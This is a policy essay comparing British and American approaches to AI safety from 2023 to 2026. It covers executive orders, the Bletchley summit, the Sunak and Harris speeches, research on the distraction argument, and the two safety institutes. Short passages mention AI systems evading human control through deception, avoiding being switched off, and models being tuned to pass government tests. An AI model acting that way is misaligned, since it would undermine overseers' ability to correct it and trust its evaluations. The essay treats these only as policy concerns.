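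The sections on rights and work still mattered. The federal government pays benefits, hires contractors and prosecutes people, so guidance to its own departments could affect far more people in 2024 than a reporting rule for models that did not yet exist. However, the order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government. A tenant whom an algorithm had wrongly rejected could still use fair housing law, but could not sue the government for failing to carry out the order.

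The order is therefore poor evidence that the United States had a rival definition of AI safety. The Biden administration added present-day harms to the British list of dangers without disputing anything on it, and used its strongest legal power on the dangers that most worried Sunak. British ministers could have put section 4.2 into a bill of their own without changing the summit's agenda.

### The claim to lead

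The order is much more competitive about leadership. Section 2(h) calls on the federal government to "lead the way" to social, economic and technical progress around the world, as the United States had in earlier periods of change. It also commits the government to "leading key global conversations and collaborations" on AI, a role that largely overlapped with the one Sunak was about to take as host of the summit.

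Section 11, "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", directed officials to work with allies, using American policy as the starting point. The secretary of state was to advance allies' "understanding of existing and planned AI-related guidance and policies of the United States". American diplomats were also to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments similar to those US companies had made, and to help develop common principles for regulation. The commerce secretary had 270 days to produce a plan for promoting global AI standards, guided by the principles in NIST's framework.

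Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House told the BBC that the order mentioned the British summit under the heading of American leadership abroad, which he took as a sign that the United States knew it was "the big player here". The mention is in the White House fact sheet, not in section 11 of the order, but his point mostly holds because the White House also chose the fact sheet's heading. The fact sheet repeats the July wording that American actions "support and complement" the summit and the G7's Hiroshima Process. It also names Britain among 20 countries that the administration had consulted, along with the EU. Those consultations were on "AI governance frameworks" in general, so they are not evidence that British officials saw a draft of the order.

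At the signing, Harris told the audience that she was about to leave for Sunak's summit, and shortly afterwards said America could "build global consensus in a way that no other country can". Biden said foreign leaders kept asking him whether the United States would lead on AI. In June he had looked to Great Britain to lead the effort that autumn. He also called the order the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety, security and trust. Sunak had announced his institute four days earlier.

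Politicians say such things at signing ceremonies, and the audience in the room was American. The instructions in section 11 deserve more weight than the speeches because they assigned work to named officials. Even these instructions were partly compatible with British policy. Britain had just asked companies for safety policies that built on the July commitments, and the US secretary of state was now supposed to encourage roughly the same thing.

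### Why Biden signed that week

Politico reported that Harris had pressed since June for a finished order that she could take to London. If so, the summit set the White House's deadline, which is the best available explanation of the signing date. This fits how she used the order in London. Fortune (2024) reports that she presented it to her audience there two days after the signing to explain how the American approach differed, and the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) described her other announcements there as building on it.

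The last stage of the work also looks like an effort to meet a deadline. According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden and his aides reviewed and finalised the order on Thursday 26 October. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70, in a week when the president was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and a new speaker of the House. Sunak announced his AI safety institute the same day. The order cannot have been a response to that announcement, because drafting followed months of meetings, and the June declaration with Britain had already mentioned that a "comprehensive approach" was being prepared.

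There were other pressures on the White House, although they do more to explain why Biden wanted an order in 2023 than why he signed it on that Monday:

- Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI. Biden was due to meet a bipartisan group of senators the next day, and he said at the signing that "we still need Congress to act". An order was the most he could do alone.
- The EU was finishing its AI law after more than two years of work, and observers expected it to pass by the end of the year. Without a policy of its own, Washington risked leaving Brussels to set the rules that American companies would follow abroad. Pouget (2023), of the Carnegie Endowment, described the order as a signal to other governments as well as a domestic measure.
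- The G7 countries agreed an 11-point code of conduct for AI companies on the day Biden signed, as GZERO Media's *Everybody wants to regulate AI* noted. The United States belongs to the G7, and Biden praised the code in his speech.

The G7 code is probably not an independent explanation for the date, because the summit may have sped up the code too. The law firm Linklaters' *Global AI Summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety* notes that the United Nations also announced an AI advisory body that week, and calls the American order the "most striking example" of the momentum around the summit. Governments often treat a big international meeting as a deadline for work already under way.

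Biden would almost certainly have signed an AI order without the Bletchley summit, though probably not that week, because he was worried about AI, Congress was slow and his allies wanted action. Harris most likely wanted the order finished both so that she would have something useful to contribute at the summit and so that people in London would talk about American policy. Neither the timing nor any other public evidence distinguishes between these motives.

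### Did the order steal Sunak's thunder?

Nover, writing the week after the summit, concluded that Biden, one of its most important absentees, had stolen some of Sunak's "thunder from abroad", mainly because the summit had produced headlines and a statement of intent, while the order "gave people something more to pore over". Dev Saxena of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, credited Sunak's office with a great event but called the order the most detailed set of AI policies the White House had ever produced. Conner thought this mattered politically because Sunak needed a success to show voters.

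Anand Menon also told Bloomberg that the timing of the American announcements was "insensitive", since Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead. The BBC wondered on the day of the signing how much would be left to discuss at Bletchley Park.

Sunak publicly welcomed the order and told a Politico podcast that he was pleased with its timing. He also praised American AI initiatives at the summit table, with Harris sitting next to him, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023). Harris told reporters that he had "shown great leadership" and that other participants had expressed "a lot of appreciation" for the American role. British diplomats argued that the order had helped focus the talks.

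All of these people had reasons to be polite, but the diplomats' argument is plausible. A summit of 28 countries can easily produce only generalities, and delegates now had a specific text from the country with most of the leading companies. It defined the models in question and listed what a government might ask developers to report.

Some of Sunak's defenders gave him credit for the order. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia accepted that one could read Harris's remarks as a "riposte to Britain's aspirations", but argued that they also showed the "galvanising effect" of Bletchley on other governments. It is fair to say that Sunak made the order arrive sooner, but not that he caused it, since the White House had been working with AI companies before he announced the summit.

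It is harder to say what Sunak lost. He lost some press coverage and any chance of presenting Britain as the first of the two countries to put legal duties on frontier developers, but he had not been trying to do that in October. The week before the signing, he had said that countries "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate". The order would have undercut him more directly in June, when he told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. By the time Biden signed it, Sunak was mostly offering a summit and a team of testers, and the order did not replace either of them.

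There is no public evidence that British officials learned of the order too late to plan around it, which would have made the timing look worse. An American official told Bloomberg that the two governments had cooperated closely on the policy announcements as well as the summit. The case for a deliberate snub therefore rests mainly on the timing and on what Biden and Harris said about American leadership. There is a much stronger case that the order drew attention away from Sunak, whether or not anyone intended it to.

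### Revocation, and a voluntary replacement

A president can revoke an earlier president's executive order. In the summer of 2024, Donald Trump's campaign was already planning to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Glover, in *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*, dates the revocation to 23 January, which is when Trump signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

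Biden's order was in force for less than 15 months. Most of its deadlines passed before it ended, so departments had time to write their reports and guidance. Developers' duty to report was more fragile because it depended on the government continuing to ask for the information. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to impose that duty because Congress had not passed an AI law, and Congress still had not passed one that preserved the duty after he left office.

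In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. He called off the signing while executives were on their way to the ceremony (Fortune, 2026), saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version with a shorter pre-release period, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026).

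| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, with computing power as a temporary test | Those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold, as judged by the director of the National Security Agency |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and red-team results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
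| Is it compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Can the government block a release? | No | No, and the order rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing |
| Who runs it | The Commerce Department, with guidance from NIST | The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with NIST's department consulted |

The 30-day period in Trump's order comes before a developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early to strengthen their defences. The public release could come later. The tests that decide which models qualify are classified and cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

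Trump's order is narrower than Biden's in nearly every respect, and companies can ignore it. But it offers the government a chance to examine the most capable models before others get them, which Biden's reporting rules did not. This makes it closer, in that respect, to the voluntary access that Sunak announced in June 2023.

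## What Sunak and Harris each meant by AI safety

Vice President Harris travelled to London the day after Biden signed the executive order, and on 1 November she proposed a definition of AI safety in a speech at the US Embassy. Sunak had given his own speech on AI safety six days earlier at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Neither leader said much about the other's policies. Sunak mentioned the United States only as one of two countries ahead of Britain in technology, and Harris mentioned the summit only to say she would attend the next day.

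### Sunak at the Royal Society

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that he would rather have talked about AI's benefits, but that the responsible thing was to address people's fears. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction. Criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI completely.

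To support this last point, he read out the one-sentence warning about extinction from AI that his government had cited in June when it announced the summit. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published it in May. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When pollsters put the same sentence to 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed.

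Sunak immediately added that nobody needed "to be losing sleep" over extinction yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders should still act because the consequences would be so serious and the developers were warning about them. This is a good reason to give extinction some attention, but it doesn't settle how much, or what a government should leave out to make room for it, which were the questions his critics cared about.

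He also took what he called the "highly unusual step" of publishing his government's analysis of AI risks, in three papers. The papers were less alarming than the speech and put the dangers in a different order.

The UK government wrote the main paper, *Frontier AI*, for discussion at the summit. It covers harms to society, such as false information, disruption to jobs and bias, before misuse and loss of control. It identifies the "overarching risk" as people losing trust in AI and so losing its benefits.

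The second paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. Officials thought that until 2025 AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. They considered digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images the most likely and the most damaging. AI might help terrorists plan attacks and develop weapons, but the need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" continue to hold back sophisticated attacks.

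The UK government's science office wrote the third, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), after consulting more than 50 experts. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models, though many of the experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. To pose one, AI systems would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The office also warned that many of the people who predicted that human-level AI was near had a commercial interest in it.

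Someone who read only the papers would probably have worried most about fraud and disinformation. Sunak did not misrepresent the papers, and he called the worst case unlikely. But beginning with weapons and building up to extinction was a political choice about emphasis that his officials' evidence did not require.

Sunak said that the companies building AI models were the only ones testing them, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But Britain would not "rush to regulate", he said, because he wanted to encourage innovation and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain would first learn to test models, through the institute he announced that day. At the summit he would seek an international statement on the risks and propose a global panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on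 Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

The institute would examine every kind of risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. That was the speech's only reference to bias.

### Harris at the US Embassy

Harris spoke for 16 minutes. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) put the audience at around 250 people from companies, civil society, universities and other governments. Theresa May, the former British prime minister, was among them.

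According to the White House transcript, Harris brought up catastrophic threats before any others. She described cyberattacks on a scale nobody had seen before, and biological weapons, designed with AI, that could endanger millions of people. These threats were "without question, profound" and demanded global action. She then said that other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples:

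- An older man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs.
- A young father goes to prison for something he did not do, because of biased facial recognition.
- People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-enabled disinformation, which she called existential for democracy.

Harris concluded that to define AI safety, governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to humanity as a whole and also to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. Her office sent reporters a text beforehand with the wording "we must", which she softened slightly at the podium to "I offer that we must".

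In debates about AI, "existential" normally refers to the end of humanity or something close to it, but Harris's examples also used it for the ruin of one person's life. The double meaning was effective in a speech, but it doesn't help a government divide its money between a harm that is certain but limited and one that is unlikely but enormous. Harris did not try to rank the harms and said only that governments must manage them all.

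She was much clearer about the law. She said the companies' voluntary commitments were "an initial step" because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, communities and democracy. She called on Congress to move quickly on legislation that would make AI safer "without stifling innovation". She also noted that many existing laws applied to AI companies.

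Finally, Harris said the administration intended its domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy", because AI developed in one country could affect billions of people elsewhere. That reasoning supports some kind of international policy, but not obviously an American one, since people in other countries might reasonably have wanted a say in it.

### What she announced

Besides an American AI safety institute, Harris announced several smaller initiatives, most of them about harms that AI was already causing.

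The largest sum came from ten private foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society, which had committed more than $200 million to work on Harris's priorities. The White House fact sheet lists five: protecting democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, helping workers through AI-driven changes, making AI more transparent and accountable, and international rules. The foundations' total was more than the £100 million (about $120 million) that Sunak had put into his taskforce, but the two sums are hard to compare because the foundations were funding advocacy, research and other work by many groups over an unstated period, while Sunak was funding a single government team.

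Harris also said that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on military AI, first issued in February. The fact sheet lists 31, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan but not China. The signatories endorsed norms such as obeying international humanitarian law, training personnel properly, and putting military AI through legal review and rigorous tests. Sunak had not discussed military AI in his speech, and his officials had left it out of their security paper.

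The White House published draft rules for the government's own use of AI the same day. Departments would have to assess the impact of systems that affect people's rights or safety, in areas such as health, employment, benefits and policing, and give people a way to appeal. The remaining initiatives were a hackathon to find ways of blocking scam calls that use cloned voices, a call for international standards on labelling AI-generated content, and a plan to work with the 38 countries of the Freedom Online Coalition to draft a pledge on governments' use of AI.

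The US communications regulator also recommended working with its British counterpart, Ofcom, on scam calls.

### The two texts side by side

| Danger | Sunak, 26 October | Harris, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | His first danger, along with chemical weapons | A danger to millions of people |
| Cyberattacks | A crime that AI could help with | Her first danger, on a new scale |
| Disinformation | A tool for criminals | A threat to democracy |
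| Loss of human control | Unlikely but extreme | Not mentioned |
| Sexual abuse | Abuse of children | Deepfakes of women |
| Bias | One of the risks the institute would explore | A cause of wrongful imprisonment |
| Wrongful loss of healthcare | Not mentioned | Her first example of present harm |

The lists overlap a good deal, and some of the shared harms, such as disinformation and sexual abuse, were already happening. Most surprisingly, Harris did not mention loss of control. American policy did cover it, since the order she had come to London to promote applied to models that might evade human control through deception. She may have thought that a general audience would take weapons more seriously than loss of control.

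The two governments' definitions are closer still. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published that month, defines AI safety broadly, as the summit did, to cover harms to "individuals, groups, organisations, nations or globally". The institute planned to test models for privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as well as for their ability to help with weapons. Harris's definition puts more stress on vulnerable people, but Sunak could probably have adopted it without changing his institute's plans.

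One real difference, which the definitions obscure, is about which AI systems a government should examine. Insurers' algorithms and facial recognition are usually narrow systems, built for one task, whereas the summit was about frontier models. The British discussion paper expressly left out powerful narrow systems and gave the image generator DALL·E 3 as an example, so it would not have covered many of the tools people use to make deepfake photographs. Of Harris's four examples, only disinformation clearly involved the models Sunak had called the summit to discuss. (The UK institute could also look at narrow systems with "high potential for harm", but it was going to focus on the most advanced AI.)

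These two meanings of safety call for different remedies. A government could test every frontier model perfectly and still miss the software that sent the young father in Harris's example to prison. To prevent that, it needs rules for the police who use the software and a way for the father to challenge the result. The American draft rules on government AI were an attempt at this. Sunak proposed nothing comparable in his speech. He mentioned "clamping down on benefit fraudsters" as an example of how AI could make the public sector more productive, but he didn't mention the danger that such a system might accuse the wrong people.

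The two leaders also disagreed about the role of law, though less in practice than in their speeches. Neither trusted companies to check themselves, but Sunak wanted the state to learn how to test models before it legislated, while Harris wanted Congress to legislate soon. No bill was about to pass, so the practical difference that week was the US executive order's reporting duties, which Britain could not match.

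Sunak had a point about frontier models, since nobody in 2023 knew quite what to regulate and the order's computing thresholds were admittedly a stopgap. His argument works much less well for present-day harms such as wrongful imprisonment and unfair denial of healthcare, which governments have long understood and can make rules about without first evaluating GPT-4. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, thought the argument failed even for catastrophic risk. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post story, he says it makes no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it". This was unfair to Sunak, who was paying for a team of testers, but it was reasonable to complain that the testers had no rules to enforce.

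Sunak wanted other countries to rely on Britain for knowledge. Britain would test the models, share its institute's work with the world and attract jobs as "a global leader in safe AI". Harris wanted other countries to rely on the United States for rules and policies they could copy. These ambitions were compatible, since a country could in principle use British test results to enforce American-style rules. They conflicted mainly over who would get the credit and whose list of risks other governments would start from.

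### Away from Bletchley Park

The White House announced Harris's trip on the day of Sunak's speech. It said the visit would advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI, and it invited journalists to a "major policy speech" in London on the summit's first day. Harris was not due at Bletchley Park until the second day, so she did not skip any session to give it. She could have spoken at the summit or in another week, but Bloomberg reported that she spoke away from the conference to get more press attention.

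Harris also invited several research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that Wednesday, so some people might have to leave Bletchley Park early, Pramod Thomas wrote in an Eastern Eye story based on Reuters reporting. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London AI company Builder.ai, called this "a huge issue" that undermined the summit's focus. Some British executives and lawmakers suspected that Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak.

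Half an hour before the speech, Harris's office sent reporters a background briefing, which Bilbassy-Charters reproduced in full. It said that many people in the debate wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and that Harris was using her time in Britain to argue that other harms needed action too. It also said that she often responded to talk of existential risk by asking "existential to whom?", and that she would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present American actions as a model for the world. The briefing did not criticise Sunak or his summit by name, but the summit was the obvious example of the focus she was arguing against.

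Her aides were blunter with Politico, whose article appears in full in Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024). They said one of her goals was to tell the world that the American approach should be the blueprint for every country, including Britain. "You're picking up what we're putting down," one White House official said. Another stressed how close the two allies were, but said the whole global community should work together on "certain issues."

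This is the best evidence that Harris meant to challenge Britain's framing. Officials volunteered it, it matches both the briefing and the speech, and they had no obvious reason to invent a disagreement with an ally. But aides like to make their boss sound bold to a Washington news outlet, so "blueprint" may overstate what the administration expected Britain to do.

British officials played down the competition. Downing Street called Harris's visit "great", according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’*, and a source there was very pleased to have "such a strong cast list" in the country talking about AI. A source in the technology department told Reuters that an American "policy blitz" during the summit was not necessarily a bad thing, but that "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." That sounds like mild irritation.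 Sunak told Harris in front of reporters in Downing Street that evening that her speech had been "incredibly significant", according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting* (2023).

Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, told reporters at Bletchley Park that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". He said companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones, so the risks from those models were near-term too.

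Clifford was right that "long-term" is a poor label for a model that might come out the following year, but his answer did not really address Harris's argument. She had distinguished between harms that people were already suffering and harms that nobody had suffered yet, and the harms from a model still in training belong in the second group however soon it comes out.

The press picked up Harris's message. The White House's selection of coverage, the American Presidency Project's *ICYMI*, includes a New York Times headline that began "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here". Bloomberg reported that her team was pleased with the attention.

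### Critics of Sunak and critics of Harris

Civil society groups had been making Harris's argument for weeks. CSIS described her speech as arguably "a more diplomatic version" of what many sceptics thought about the summit. The Tech Oversight Project, an American campaign group, led a coalition that wrote to thank her for drawing attention to harms people already faced.

The day before Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, a panel there criticised his priorities. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quotes Ben Brooks, head of policy at Stability AI, saying that the emphasis on frontier AI reduced the discussion to "a small basket of speculative risks" and ignored many everyday ones. Gina Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge, worried that a few companies would build new monopolies and dictate the terms of the economy, which she said was not on the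 summit's agenda. Other panellists wanted better protection for the workers who label data for AI models. After the speech, Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union complained that the summit had excluded workers and unions.

Brooks also called for competition policy, which would have helped a smaller company like his, so he had a commercial interest here. Neff's point is harder to dismiss. The British discussion paper raised the concentration of market power, but Sunak left it out of his list of dangers.

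According to the Washington Post story, Harris's office also helped to make sure that Sunak's summit invited civil society leaders. Those expected to attend included Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI researcher Deb Raji, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. If the story is right, the Americans were trying to broaden participation in the British summit as well as criticising it from London. British officials may have welcomed the help, since one of the main complaints against them was that they had invited so few people from civil society.

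Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, defended the narrow agenda with the usual British argument that it avoided duplicating the G7's work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also defended it. He considered extreme and near-term risks equally important but thought people should not wait until "the eve of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or surpasses people) to discuss its dangers.

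Harris got the opposite criticism. The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023) complained that she had used the language of civil rights, with which she was comfortable, when sometimes the issue was that the technology "might kill all of us". The columnist also objected to her examples, arguing that people already lose their healthcare by mistake, go to prison wrongly and spread disinformation without AI, and that AI might make fewer of these errors than humans do.

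It might, but this depends on the system and on whether victims can appeal, and Harris had not claimed that these problems began with AI. The complaint that she diluted attention to extreme risk is only partly fair. She put weapons and cyberattacks before her own examples, and nearly all the new duties the executive order placed on developers concerned catastrophic risk. But she left out loss of control, so a listener new to the subject would not have learned from her about the risk that most worried many of the scientists Sunak had quoted.

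### Does one kind of risk crowd out the other?

Sunak's critics often assumed that attention to extinction takes attention away from present-day harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument and set it out formally. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from real harms.

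For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find little support for most of these claims. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. On politicians, they point out that Biden's order covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that the governor of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede there could be some trade-offs, but conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported".

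Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers' co-authors, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so they were not all neutral. Most of their reasoning still holds up, though their defence of the British summit is weaker. They compare it to climate summits, which rightly put global warming ahead of air pollution and lost habitats. But nobody thinks a climate summit covers the whole environment. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and Harris objected that "AI safety" should mean more than the summit's agenda.

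Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract ordinary people. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news items about existential risks, some read five about immediate risks, some read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening paragraphs that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

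Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them worry less about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

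The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Only the second experiment had British participants, so a replication in Britain would be useful. Together, the experiments are still decent evidence that warnings like Sunak's do not make the public stop caring about bias or disinformation.

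Hoes and Gilardi's findings are weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a two-day summit with about 100 places can cover both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, similarly argues that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical issues in some of the most influential international initiatives. This gap could appear because extreme risks crowded out the others, but it could also appear because officials deliberately left present-day harms to other bodies, as Britain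 said it had, so the important question is whether those bodies did the work.

Experts still disagree about which AI risks to prioritise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% chose them. The centralisation of power ranked second, with 23.5%, and 22.1% chose disinformation. This spread fits Harris's "full spectrum" better than the summit's main focus on misuse and loss of control. Neither Sunak nor Harris had listed the centralisation of power as a danger, though Neff had raised a similar concern at the Royal Society.

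## Two AI safety institutes announced within a week

In his Royal Society speech on 26 October, Sunak announced that Britain would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute". He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because the leading companies had already trusted it, "uniquely in the world", with privileged access to their models.

On 1 November, six days after Britain announced its AI safety institute, Gina Raimondo welcomed it in her opening remarks at Bletchley Park and announced that the United States would create its own inside NIST. Harris repeated the news at the US Embassy that afternoon. Britain launched its institute the next day, as the summit closed. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, quoted Raimondo as saying that the two institutes would work "together in lockstep".

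Harris said that she and Biden "have established" the American institute, according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), while Raimondo said the United States "will create" it. Raimondo's wording was more accurate, because NIST did not formally establish the institute until February 2024, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

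Britain announced and opened its institute before the United States did. But it could open the institute within a week because the institute was the Frontier AI Taskforce, renamed and made permanent, with the same chair, advisers and researchers. The UK government's founding paper, published that month, describes both the taskforce and the institute as the first state body of its kind.

### How Britain got access to models

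The British institute's origins go back to a meeting at Downing Street in May 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic first had a polite discussion with Sunak about AI and the British economy. Sunak then surprised them by asking about the risks, and got each to agree to let his government test models before release. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

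When Sunak announced this promise in June, his officials had negotiated its wording with the companies but not the technical details. They then asked for the model weights, which would have let them examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and they feared that giving them to one government would make it hard to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. British officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

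British testers would use the models on the companies' own computers, so a company could watch the tests and, some researchers worried, adjust its model to pass them. According to TIME, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gives detailed advice on the first can do the same for the second.

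The arrangement was workable but left the companies in a strong position, because Britain had no law to compel them. Officials therefore thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to press for deeper access. The existing access was also less settled than Sunak suggested at the Royal Society. The companies had promised it to the taskforce, and in the founding paper the government says only that it "will seek" the same access for the institute.

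### What the American institute was for

The new institute was to take on much of the work that the executive order had just given NIST. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute would develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and provide environments where researchers could test models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on Harris's announcements adds that the institute would run its own evaluations, including red-teaming, and write technical guidance for regulators considering new rules.

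Raimondo and the White House described this institute differently on the same day. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), she planned to tell delegates that they had come to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI". She attributed those dangers to misuse and to systems that might not operate as people intend, the main risks on the British agenda. She also spoke of the institute's "frontier AI safety mission". According to the White House fact sheet, the institute would help regulators with watermarking, privacy and "harmful algorithmic discrimination", none of which appears in Raimondo's prepared remarks.

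Both descriptions were accurate, and each suited its audience. Raimondo could present the institute at Bletchley Park as a contribution to frontier AI safety, and Harris could present it in London as part of a broader programme. This suggests that the institute was not a means of pressing Harris's disagreement with Sunak about which risks come first.

### The two institutes compared

| | UK institute | US institute |
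|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Starting point | The Frontier AI Taskforce and its research team | NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and the tasks in the executive order |
| Mission | To "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI | To lead the US government's work on AI safety and trust |
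| Main functions | Test advanced models, do safety research and share information | Develop standards and testing guidance, provide test environments and evaluate models |
| Money announced in 2023 | An initial £100 million for the taskforce, then yearly funding for the rest of the decade if still needed | No figure in Raimondo's prepared remarks or the White House fact sheet |
| Staff at the start | The taskforce's researchers | NIST's existing experts, with a consortium of outside partners |
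| Access to models | Three companies' promise to the taskforce | No comparable promise |
| Relation to regulation | Not a regulator, but its findings would inform British policy | No power to make rules, but it would write guidance for regulators |

The UK government said it would continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount until the end of the decade, provided the institute showed that it still needed the money. The government did not give the amount in the founding paper. Two other parts of the taskforce's work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities, stayed with the ministry.

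The institute also got priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of supercomputers that the government was building. The institute's own safety research could require a lot of computing power, unlike testing a model through a company's chat interface.

The American institute started with much less money. Congress decides what federal agencies can spend, so Biden could not give the institute a large budget on his own. In January 2025 TIME put the British institute's budget at around ten times the American one's, which implies about $13 million for the United States. The comparison uses the £100 million that the British government had described as an initial investment, so the gap in yearly spending may have been smaller.

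The funding gap was still large in May 2026, when the New York Times reported that Britain had put £360 million (about $480 million) into its institute, while the American one, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would receive about $10 million that year. Even if the British money had to last ten years, Britain would be spending almost five times as much per year. The United States therefore had a much smaller institute than Britain, despite its much larger AI industry. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the British institute the only well-resourced one in the world.

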